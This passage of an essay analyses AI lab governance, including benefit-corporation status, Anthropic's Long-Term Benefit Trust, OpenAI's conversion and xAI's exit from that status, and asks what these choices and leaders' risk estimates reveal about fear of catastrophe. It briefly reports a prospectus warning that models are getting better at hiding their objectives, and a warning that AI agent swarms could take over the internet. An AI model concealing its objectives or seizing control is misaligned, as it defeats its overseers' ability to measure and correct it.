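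Two failures are slim evidence for a general rule, as Fried and Reiter partly acknowledge, and the structure at Ben & Jerry's had worked tolerably for 20 years. Stokel-Walker reports that an independent review found OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman over a breakdown in trust, not over AI safety. If so, the OpenAI case is a poor example of guardians pursuing their mission too zealously.

The dismissal may even support the opposite lesson, since the directors had the legal power to remove Altman but could not make his removal last. The *Harvard Law Review*'s *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* treats the episode as a sign of "amoral drift", the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales's term for the gradual loss of a company's social mission under market pressure. On that reading, OpenAI's directors were too weak, and giving investors a formal power to dismiss them would have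 weakened them further.

### Who should be able to end the trust?

The main objection to a kill switch is that investors are most likely to want to use it when the trust is doing its job. Releasing the imagined risky model, for example, would make stockholders better off on average, but the expected harm to other people would be much larger. If the trust's directors blocked the release, investors who cared only about their own returns would vote to end the trust.

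Fried and Reiter's reassurance does not help much here. They expect investors to hold back when the danger is real, but 999 times out of 1,000 this model would cause no disaster. A justified refusal would therefore usually look like needless caution, which is when they think investors would override the trust. Trustees who foresaw this might never object, and the trust would then seem to outsiders to get on well with everyone.

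Fried and Reiter concede that the switch makes guardians less able to protect the mission, but they predict that few companies will choose guardians whom investors cannot remove. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati adopted no guardians at the AI companies they founded after leaving OpenAI. A trust that investors can end may therefore be the most that many founders and investors will accept. Fried and Reiter also argue that guardians at one or two companies do society little good if less careful rivals pick up whatever those companies turn down. That weakens the case for guardians of either kind, unless most of the industry has them.

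Attorneys general, like investors, could remove bad guardians. OpenAI's Foundation directors answer to these officials, who earn nothing from a release. Fried and Reiter doubt that the officials have the will, money or political strength to supervise the company closely. For the most dangerous decisions, though, even a sometimes distracted attorney general may be a better supervisor than an investor who profits when the model is released.

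### What Anthropic's prospectus changed

Anthropic has changed its structure twice since Fried and Reiter described it. Under the charter they examined, some board decisions required the approval of either a director chosen by investors or 61% of the directors in office. The trust's four directors made up only 57% of a full board, so they could not make those decisions alone. The September charter dropped this rule, according to loops, although a private agreement with investors may still give their director some powers.

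The October prospectus made a bigger change by giving the founders 50.1% of the general vote. Fried and Reiter had already noted that the founders might be able to obstruct the kill switch even with a little under 2% of the company each. If the switch still exists and depends on general votes, outside investors now cannot use it without votes from the founders.

If Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, outside investors would have lost the protection against overcautious trustees that Fried values, unless the founders agreed with them. People who feared that Wall Street would end the trust could worry less. But two of the founders, Dario and Daniela Amodei, run the company, and Daniela Amodei also chairs its board, so they would share the power to overrule the trustees who are there to keep a check on them.

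## Whether taking or dropping the status reveals beliefs about catastrophe

Anthropic kept benefit status when it listed, OpenAI adopted it under pressure from two attorneys general, and xAI dropped it without an announcement. These choices do not show that Dario Amodei fears catastrophe the most of the three leaders and Elon Musk the least, because the status usually places very little burden on a leader, even one who does not fear catastrophe.

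### Costly signals

The economist Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how an act can reveal something that observers cannot see. In his model, employers can see how much education an applicant has but not how productive the applicant will be. Some workers produce 2 units of value and the rest produce 1. Education makes nobody more productive, but each year of it takes effort and fees worth 1 unit for a less productive worker and half a unit for a more productive one.

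Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with enough education and 1 to everyone else, and each year of education costs a less productive worker 1 and a more productive worker 0.5. If employers require a year and a half, a less productive worker would spend 1.5 to gain 1, and doesn't enrol. A more productive worker would spend 0.75 to gain 1, and does. Employers can then tell the two groups apart, as they can with any requirement between one and two years. If they require only half a year, everyone enrols and employers can't tell who is more productive.

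A costly signal in this sense must cost less for people who have the hidden quality than for people who lack it, and it must cost the second group enough to deter them from sending it. An act that costs everyone the same large sum doesn't meet the first condition.

Adopting public benefit corporation (PBC) status is fairly weak evidence that a founder fears catastrophe. A Delaware PBC takes on light duties that stockholders can rarely enforce. The status lets founders refuse a dangerous project without inventing a business reason. That freedom is more useful to founders who fear catastrophe, but those who don't can still advertise the company's public purpose.

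The main drawback of PBC status is that investors may dislike it. The Associated Press reported shortly before Anthropic's listing that shareholders generally do not prefer the form because it gives the board more power. Dorff and colleagues found that PBCs raised smaller funding rounds than other companies but could not establish that the status was the cause. A founder who fears catastrophe probably finds this drawback easier to justify, so adopting the status is some evidence of that fear.

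### How far one act should move an estimate

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an act counts as evidence for or against a hypothesis. It is the probability of the act if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the prior odds of the hypothesis by this ratio gives the updated odds.

The following percentages are invented for illustration. Suppose an observer thinks a founder is equally likely to fear catastrophe or not, which is odds of 1 to 1. Suppose also that 60% of founders who fear catastrophe would adopt benefit status, and 40% of those who do not:

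likelihood ratio = 60% ÷ 40% = 1.5

new odds = 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 to 1, or a 60% chance that the founder fears catastrophe

Counting founders gives the same result. If 60 of 100 founders who fear catastrophe adopt the status, and 40 of 100 who don't fear it also adopt it, then 60 of the 100 adopters fear catastrophe. Learning that a founder adopted the status therefore raises an observer's estimate that the founder fears catastrophe from 50% to 60%. The estimate covers only the founder's beliefs, not whether catastrophe is likely.

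A more burdensome commitment than public benefit corporation status can be much stronger evidence that founders fear catastrophe, but only if it deters founders who lack that fear more than it deters those who have it.

| Act | Chance if the founder fears catastrophe | Chance if not | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the fear, starting from 50% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking benefit status | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 60% | 27% |
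| A commitment that is equally hard for both | 6% | 4% | 1.5 | 60% | 27% |
| A commitment that is hard mainly for founders without the fear | 30% | 3% | 10 | 91% | 71% |

An observer can multiply the likelihood ratios of several signals only if the signals are independent. Three independent signals, each with a ratio of 1.5, would move even odds to about 3.4 to 1, or 77%. But if a company's legal form, its mission statement and its chief executive's interviews all came from one decision to present the company as responsible, they are closer to one signal than to three.

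### What the leaders have said about the odds

Leaders' statements are more direct evidence of their beliefs than their choice of legal form, though neither requires much commitment. People in the AI industry use "p(doom)" as shorthand for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.

| Date | Leader | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Sam Altman | AI will "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" |
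| October 2023 | Dario Amodei | A 10% to 25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation |
| March 2024 | Elon Musk | About a 10% or 20% chance that AI ends humanity |
| October 2024 | Elon Musk | A 10% to 20% chance that AI "goes bad" |
| February 2025 | Elon Musk | About a 20% chance of annihilation |
| September 2025 | Dario Amodei | A 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" |
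| July 2026 | Sam Altman | AI probably won't kill everyone, but no number |
| September 2026 | Dario Amodei | AI companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models |
| September 2026 | Sam Altman | Even a single-digit risk of extinction is unacceptable |
| October 2026 | Sam Altman | The chance that AI ends civilisation is "non-zero" |

The figures do not all measure the same thing, because some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control (Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*). Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who himself gives a figure of 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who offers such a number "is really just making a wild guess". A difference of five or ten percentage points between two leaders' figures may therefore not reflect any difference in belief.

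Amodei's estimate of the risk of catastrophe has changed little, but his recommendations have become more urgent. In January 2026, he rejected "doomerism" in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), describing it as the false and self-fulfilling belief that doom is inevitable and, more broadly, as a quasi-religious way of thinking about the risks. By September, he had concluded in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that investing in safety was no longer enough, because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. He told CBS News that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026). He also warned that within six to 12 months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet.

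Altman has moved in the other direction on numbers. *Quote of the day by OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) recalls his 2015 remark, which ended by saying there would be great companies in the meantime, so he may have been half joking. In July 2026 he declined to give a figure, according to *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (TMZ, 2026). *OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'* (Reuters, 2026) reports that when an interviewer asked in September about a 10% chance of extinction, he said he did not know how anyone could make such an estimate. *OpenAI's Sam Altman rules out IPO this year* (The News International, 2026) gives his fuller answer, which was that "whether it's 10 or eight or six", companies have a tremendous responsibility and cannot let profit get in the way.

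In a post that month, Altman named two outcomes to avoid: humans losing control of AI, and one person, company or country using AI to gain enormous power (Scribner, 2026, *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*). In early October he said the world should put up with some bad uses of AI but not with "catastrophic risks" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*). Revell (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks*, presents these remarks as resistance to Anthropic's call for slower development, although Altman had agreed with Amodei in September that developers needed to pace themselves.

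Scribner notes that by September 2026 all three men were calling for a slowdown. Two of them ran PBCs, but Musk had merged his AI company into SpaceX, an ordinary corporation, so a company's legal form is a poor guide to what its leader says about the danger.

### Anthropic: the evidence for sincere fear

Most of Amodei's public estimates come too late to show what he believed in 2021, when Anthropic took benefit status. Better evidence is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper on how machine learning systems might cause accidents, which he co-wrote before he had a company to promote. Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic with him, was another co-author. The paper does not predict extinction, but it shows that both men were concerned about dangerous AI before they could use that concern commercially.

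The timing also supports their case. Anthropic adopted the status more than a year before ChatGPT turned AI into a mass-market product, when few customers were choosing a supplier by its views on catastrophe. The founders write in their letter to prospective shareholders that they started the company in large part "to help the world realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

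The Long-Term Benefit Trust is much stronger evidence of a belief in catastrophe than the status is. Anthropic's founders could have stopped at a charter clause if they wanted only a good reputation. In 2023 they also arranged for trustees with no financial stake to choose a growing share of the board, and eventually most of it. This is a serious loss for founders who care mainly about profit or control, but founders who worry about what they or their successors might one day be tempted to release gain someone able to stop them. The trust therefore meets Spence's condition, that a signal be harder to send for those who lack the quality it signals, far better than the status does.

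The founders handed over power in 2023, but they weakened this evidence when they listed the company, because they kept a hold on the board seat that would matter most in a dispute with the trust. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the trust elects only three directors by itself. The trust also nominates the seventh director, who could break a tie, but the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control, must consent to that director's appointment or removal.

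Their promise to give away 80% of their wealth suggests that money is not their main motive. It is little evidence of what they believe about AI, since someone who worried mostly about malaria could make the same pledge.

### Anthropic: recruitment, reputation and legal cover

The first rival explanation is recruitment. *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* argues that OpenAI once hired many talented people because it was a nonprofit, and that Anthropic now does the same by publicly saying what appeals to effective altruists and rationalists, two movements that have long worried about AI risk. This explanation works even for 2021, when Anthropic was a new laboratory with no product. It had few customers to impress but badly needed researchers, and many of the best candidates cared about safety.

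Customers and investors later became an audience. Anthropic courts business customers by stressing how seriously it takes safety, and Ortutay writes that the combination of AI's enormous risk and enormous potential is in some ways the company's main selling point. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that critics have long called this "doom marketing". They mean that a company that warns about the power of its products is also boasting about them.

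Legal cover is another reason for founders to take the status. Those who dislike being second-guessed by investors would value Delaware's safe harbour even if they did not think AI was dangerous.

If companies took benefit status only for reputation, we would expect them to keep visible commitments that demand little and drop more demanding ones. Anthropic kept its benefit status and withdrew its promise to pause, which fits this pattern. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a critique that draws on this withdrawal and Anthropic's lobbying to conclude that the company's real purpose is to develop advanced AI for commercial and strategic reasons rather than to reduce existential risk reliably. Amodei maintains that Anthropic has always argued for well-considered regulation. The Pentagon dispute also counts against a purely commercial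 reading, because Anthropic kept its restrictions when a powerful customer wanted them removed.

A company can adopt benefit status out of both sincere concern and a desire for good branding, and Amodei's strategy depends on the two being compatible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* he writes that Anthropic set out to make AI companies compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top". If that plan works, a reputation for safety will be profitable, so evidence that Anthropic profits from its reputation is not evidence of bad faith. But the more profitable the reputation becomes, the more attractive benefit status is to founders who don't fear catastrophe, and the less an observer can infer from the status about a founder's beliefs.

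Anthropic revealed less about its beliefs by keeping the status in November 2026 than by taking it in 2021, because by then nearly all founders would have kept it, whether or not they feared catastrophe. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had listed the status among the things investors should look at, and investors still valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. They might have paid more for an ordinary corporation, but dropping the status weeks before a listing would have damaged the reputation that Anthropic was selling.

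### OpenAI: whose beliefs?

Several parties negotiated OpenAI's conversion in October 2025. Investors had demanded ordinary shares, OpenAI's leaders proposed a structure, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware would not accept it until OpenAI changed it. The outcome shows what they would all accept, so it is weak evidence of what any one of them privately believed about catastrophe.

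The attorneys general left Altman few alternatives. Suppose, again for illustration, that under their pressure a leader who feared catastrophe would have accepted a PBC 95% of the time, and a leader who did not fear it would have accepted one 90% of the time. The likelihood ratio is about 1.06, which would raise an observer's estimate that Altman feared catastrophe from 50% to 51%. Even that increase is doubtful, because the new status loosened OpenAI's duty to its mission.

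The December 2024 plan, which would have left the nonprofit a minority stockholder, is better evidence of what OpenAI's leaders wanted than the later terms are, because they drew it up before the attorneys general obtained their concessions. Leaders who feared catastrophe might have proposed it to raise money that OpenAI could not get otherwise, but leaders who thought the old limits were pointless might have proposed it too. The plan shows that they were willing to give up tight limits, whatever their reason.

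The safety-only clause may be only weak evidence of what the attorneys general believed about catastrophe. Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings had a legal duty to protect a charity whose mission concerns all of humanity, so they had reason to insist on the clause even if they thought catastrophe very unlikely.

OpenAI's founding as a nonprofit in 2015 is better evidence of Altman's own beliefs. In *Altman深度访谈*, a Chinese account of his October 2026 interview with *Vanity Fair*, 赵 reports that Altman said the non-zero chance of AI ending civilisation was one of the reasons for starting OpenAI. The founders gave up the right to own shares in it, a real sacrifice for anyone who expected it to become valuable. This evidence is also ambiguous if Samin is right that the nonprofit form attracted talent, because the founders may have chosen it to help them recruit. Altman holds no direct stake in OpenAI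 and told the magazine he wished he had taken one.

### xAI: Musk's estimates before and after the exit

Musk's public estimates of the risk of catastrophe did not fall around May 2024, by which time the benefit status was gone. They should have fallen if he dropped the status because he had stopped fearing catastrophe. In March 2024 he told the Abundance Summit in California that he probably agreed with Hinton's figure of about 10% or 20%. He gave the same range at an investment conference in Saudi Arabia that October, and the top of that range on Joe Rogan's podcast in February 2025. Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, says his figure has hovered between 10% and 20%.

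Routine work on the charter before a funding round explains why xAI dropped the status at least as well as a change in Musk's beliefs does. Musk then lost track of the company's legal status, so he is unlikely to have changed it because of a considered judgment about human extinction. His private estimate of the risk could still have fallen before his public one, and he had reasons to keep sounding worried, including a lawsuit that accused OpenAI of betraying its safety mission.

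Nobody outside the company noticed xAI's exit from benefit status for more than a year, so it was not a signal in Spence's sense. An unannounced act can still be good evidence, because it is not done for an audience. The exit suggests that xAI valued the status less than some modest convenience, such as fewer votes for minority investors. That reflects a judgment about the status, not necessarily about catastrophe, since a founder who thought the status did nothing for safety could have dropped it while fearing catastrophe as much as before.

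Suppose that 30% of founders who feared catastrophe would have dropped a weak status in these circumstances, compared with 40% of founders who did not fear it. The likelihood ratio is 0.75, so an observer who initially put the chance that a founder feared catastrophe at 50% should lower it to 43%. Musk's earlier conduct had already shown that a stated fear may have little effect on what a person builds. In March 2023 he incorporated xAI and signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause work on their most powerful systems for six months.

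### When fear favours free hands

A founder may refuse to be bound because they fear catastrophe. For example, a founder might believe that whoever first builds very powerful AI will largely decide how safe it is. They might put the chance of catastrophe at 10% if their own company is first and 30% if a rival is, and consider the two equally likely to be first. A strict public commitment would cut the 10% risk to 8%, but would slow the company enough to reduce its chance of being first from 50% to 35%.

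| | Without the commitment | With the commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Founder's company is first | 50% × 10% = 5% | 35% × 8% = 2.8% |
| A rival is first | 50% × 30% = 15% | 65% × 30% = 19.5% |
| Total chance of catastrophe | 20% | 22.3% |

This founder should reject the commitment to make catastrophe less likely. A founder who trusts rivals should accept it, because if a rival's AI would also carry a 10% risk, the total risk is 10% without the commitment and 9.3% with it. Two founders with the same fear of catastrophe can therefore make opposite choices because they disagree about their competitors.

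Leaders at all three companies have reasoned along these lines. Musk has said he helped found OpenAI because he thought Google took the danger too lightly, and he later accused OpenAI of abandoning its mission. Amodei writes that not building AI "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers" or deprives humanity of AI's benefits. Kaplan defended Anthropic's decision to withdraw its promise to pause by arguing that pausing alone would help nobody. According to 赵, Altman thinks a company that releases nothing risks a different disaster, in which a few hold all the power.

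The argument is weak evidence of anyone's beliefs, because someone who simply wants to win can make it too, and most people find it easy to believe that they are more trustworthy than their competitors. A commentary that White quotes in *Activity tagged "Anthropic"* says that Anthropic really does believe that it alone is sufficiently concerned about superintelligence, and that this belief "excuses decision after decision". On this account, Anthropic's belief is sincere but does very little to restrain the company.

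The argument also applies less well to benefit status than to a promise to pause. Neither Delaware nor Nevada law would have stopped xAI's directors from racing ahead, because they could have said that beating a careless rival served society, so dropping the status hardly helped xAI move faster.

### How Anthropic's prospectus describes extinction

Anthropic's prospectus warns about catastrophe in careful terms. Its central sentence cites concerns "raised both within our organization and by other researchers" (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). These concerns are that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if companies build and run it without appropriate safeguards, particularly if people misuse it or let it act with a high degree of autonomy.

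The sentence says that some people are worried, but it gives no probability and does not say whether the company's leaders share the worry. It also makes the danger conditional on a lack of safeguards. Amodei goes further in interviews, where his 10% to 25% is his own estimate for the world as he expects it to be. Mowshowitz complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. He says Anthropic is trying to sound as normal as possible by playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

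Other passages are more concrete. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the filing warns that models have become better at hiding their objectives, so Anthropic may become worse at measuring whether they are safe. The filing also warns that the insurance industry as a whole may be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the filing also admits that capabilities may advance faster than the company can develop safety measures.

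Companies write risk factors to avoid being sued. US securities law requires them to disclose material risks, and investors who lose money can sue over a misleading omission. An unnecessary warning costs a company much less than a lawsuit, so lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of. The length of Anthropic's risk section is therefore weak evidence that the company fears catastrophe. Mills counts 69,800 words on risk, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, and describes Anthropic as the first company in modern history to go to such existential extremes.

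Anthropic's lawyers also had little choice about the central sentence. In September Jacob Coxon had resigned from the company with a public warning about extinction. Evan Hubinger, the company's alignment science lead, stayed but put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10%, according to *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (CBS News, 2026). The State of AI, a website, observed before the listing that if the filing played down the danger, Hubinger would be on record contradicting it. The filing would therefore have needed much the same words even if the company's leaders had privately dismissed the danger.

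Musk's estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe overlaps with Amodei's, and SpaceX owned xAI when it listed in June 2026. Yet SpaceX's filing had only 38 pages of risk factors out of more than 250, and according to Mills, they were less extreme than Anthropic's. Some of the difference is because AI is a smaller part of SpaceX's business. Even so, someone relying on the prospectuses would infer a gap between the two chief executives' estimates that does not appear in their interviews.

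### Belief about the odds and willingness to pay

How likely a leader thinks catastrophe is and how much the leader would give up to prevent it are separate matters. Restraint makes sense to a leader when

reduction in the chance of catastrophe × value placed on avoiding it > cost of restraint

This formula does not include the total chance of catastrophe. One founder may put that chance at 20% but think the company's own restraint would lower it only to 19.9%. Another may put it at 2% and think restraint would lower it to 1%. The second founder expects restraint to reduce the risk by ten times as many percentage points, and so should be willing to pay ten times as much for it if both value avoiding catastrophe equally.

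Two boards that accept the same 1 in 1,000 estimate for the imagined risky model can also decide differently because one gives more weight to harm to strangers. An outsider would be wrong to take that board's refusal as a sign of a higher estimate.

In September, Altman would not say whether the risk was ten, eight or six per cent, but he said that companies should act as though nobody could tolerate it. Shontell reports that he would have no problem defying his investors if he had to pause or stop development. Both statements concern what he would sacrifice to avoid a catastrophe rather than how likely he thinks one is, and nobody has yet seen him make a sacrifice on that scale. Umoh (2026), in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, describes a general pattern of leaders calling the technology potentially catastrophic while racing to make it more powerful. That pattern could mean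 that the leaders would give up little to reduce the risk, that they distrust their rivals, or that they do not mean their warnings.

Benefit status is mainly evidence about whether a company's leaders are willing to give up profit for the public. It allows directors to do this, so a founder who never expects to has less use for it. But it does not show how much profit they would give up, because it does not commit them to any particular amount.

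### Acts that would tell more

A charter clause that required a pause under stated conditions, and that only independent trustees could remove, would reveal far more about a founder's beliefs than benefit status does. A founder who did not fear catastrophe would be risking a great deal of money for a benefit they did not believe in. If 30% of fearful founders and 3% of others make such a commitment, as assumed earlier, seeing the clause raises an observer's estimate of the probability that a founder fears catastrophe from 50% to 91%. Its absence lowers the estimate only to 42%, because most fearful founders would not make the commitment either, some because they distrust rivals. No leading developer is known to have adopted such a clause, which alone is weak evidence against their sincerity.

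Delaying a finished product is evidence of a company's beliefs when outsiders can see what the delay costs and rivals keep selling. Altman told *Vanity Fair* that OpenAI had halted the release of a model, Astra 6.1, because it failed the company's safety standards. He also told *Fortune* that this was an ill-advised time for a stock market listing, given everything happening with safety. Either decision could reflect fear of catastrophe, but the halt might instead reflect fear of lawsuits and regulators after the Hugging Face break-in, and the listing might have been put off for ordinary financial reasons.

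A company that offers to slow down if everyone else does gives up nothing until the others accept. In June 2026 Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower development, provided that its global peers agreed and someone could enforce the agreement. The offer makes sense for a company that fears catastrophe and distrusts its rivals, but it is also safe for a company that expects no agreement. Observers would learn much more from how Anthropic responded to a workable agreement, especially one that kept it in second place.

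Personal sacrifice can be convincing, but it reveals only the beliefs of the person who makes it. *Welcome to the P(Doom) Economy* (Winnerman, 2026) reports that Coxon gave up stock options in a company that was about to go public, although he had been there only a few months and the sum may have been modest. Hubinger warned of extinction in the same week and kept his job. An observer who knew only that Coxon left and Hubinger stayed would have guessed that they disagreed about the danger.

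Private records from the time of each decision would be even better evidence: what Anthropic's founders wrote to one another in 2021, what OpenAI's leaders told investors about the December 2024 plan, and what Musk's advisers said about the Nevada filing. People deceive themselves and their colleagues in private too, but a message its writer never expected outsiders to read is less likely to be advertising.
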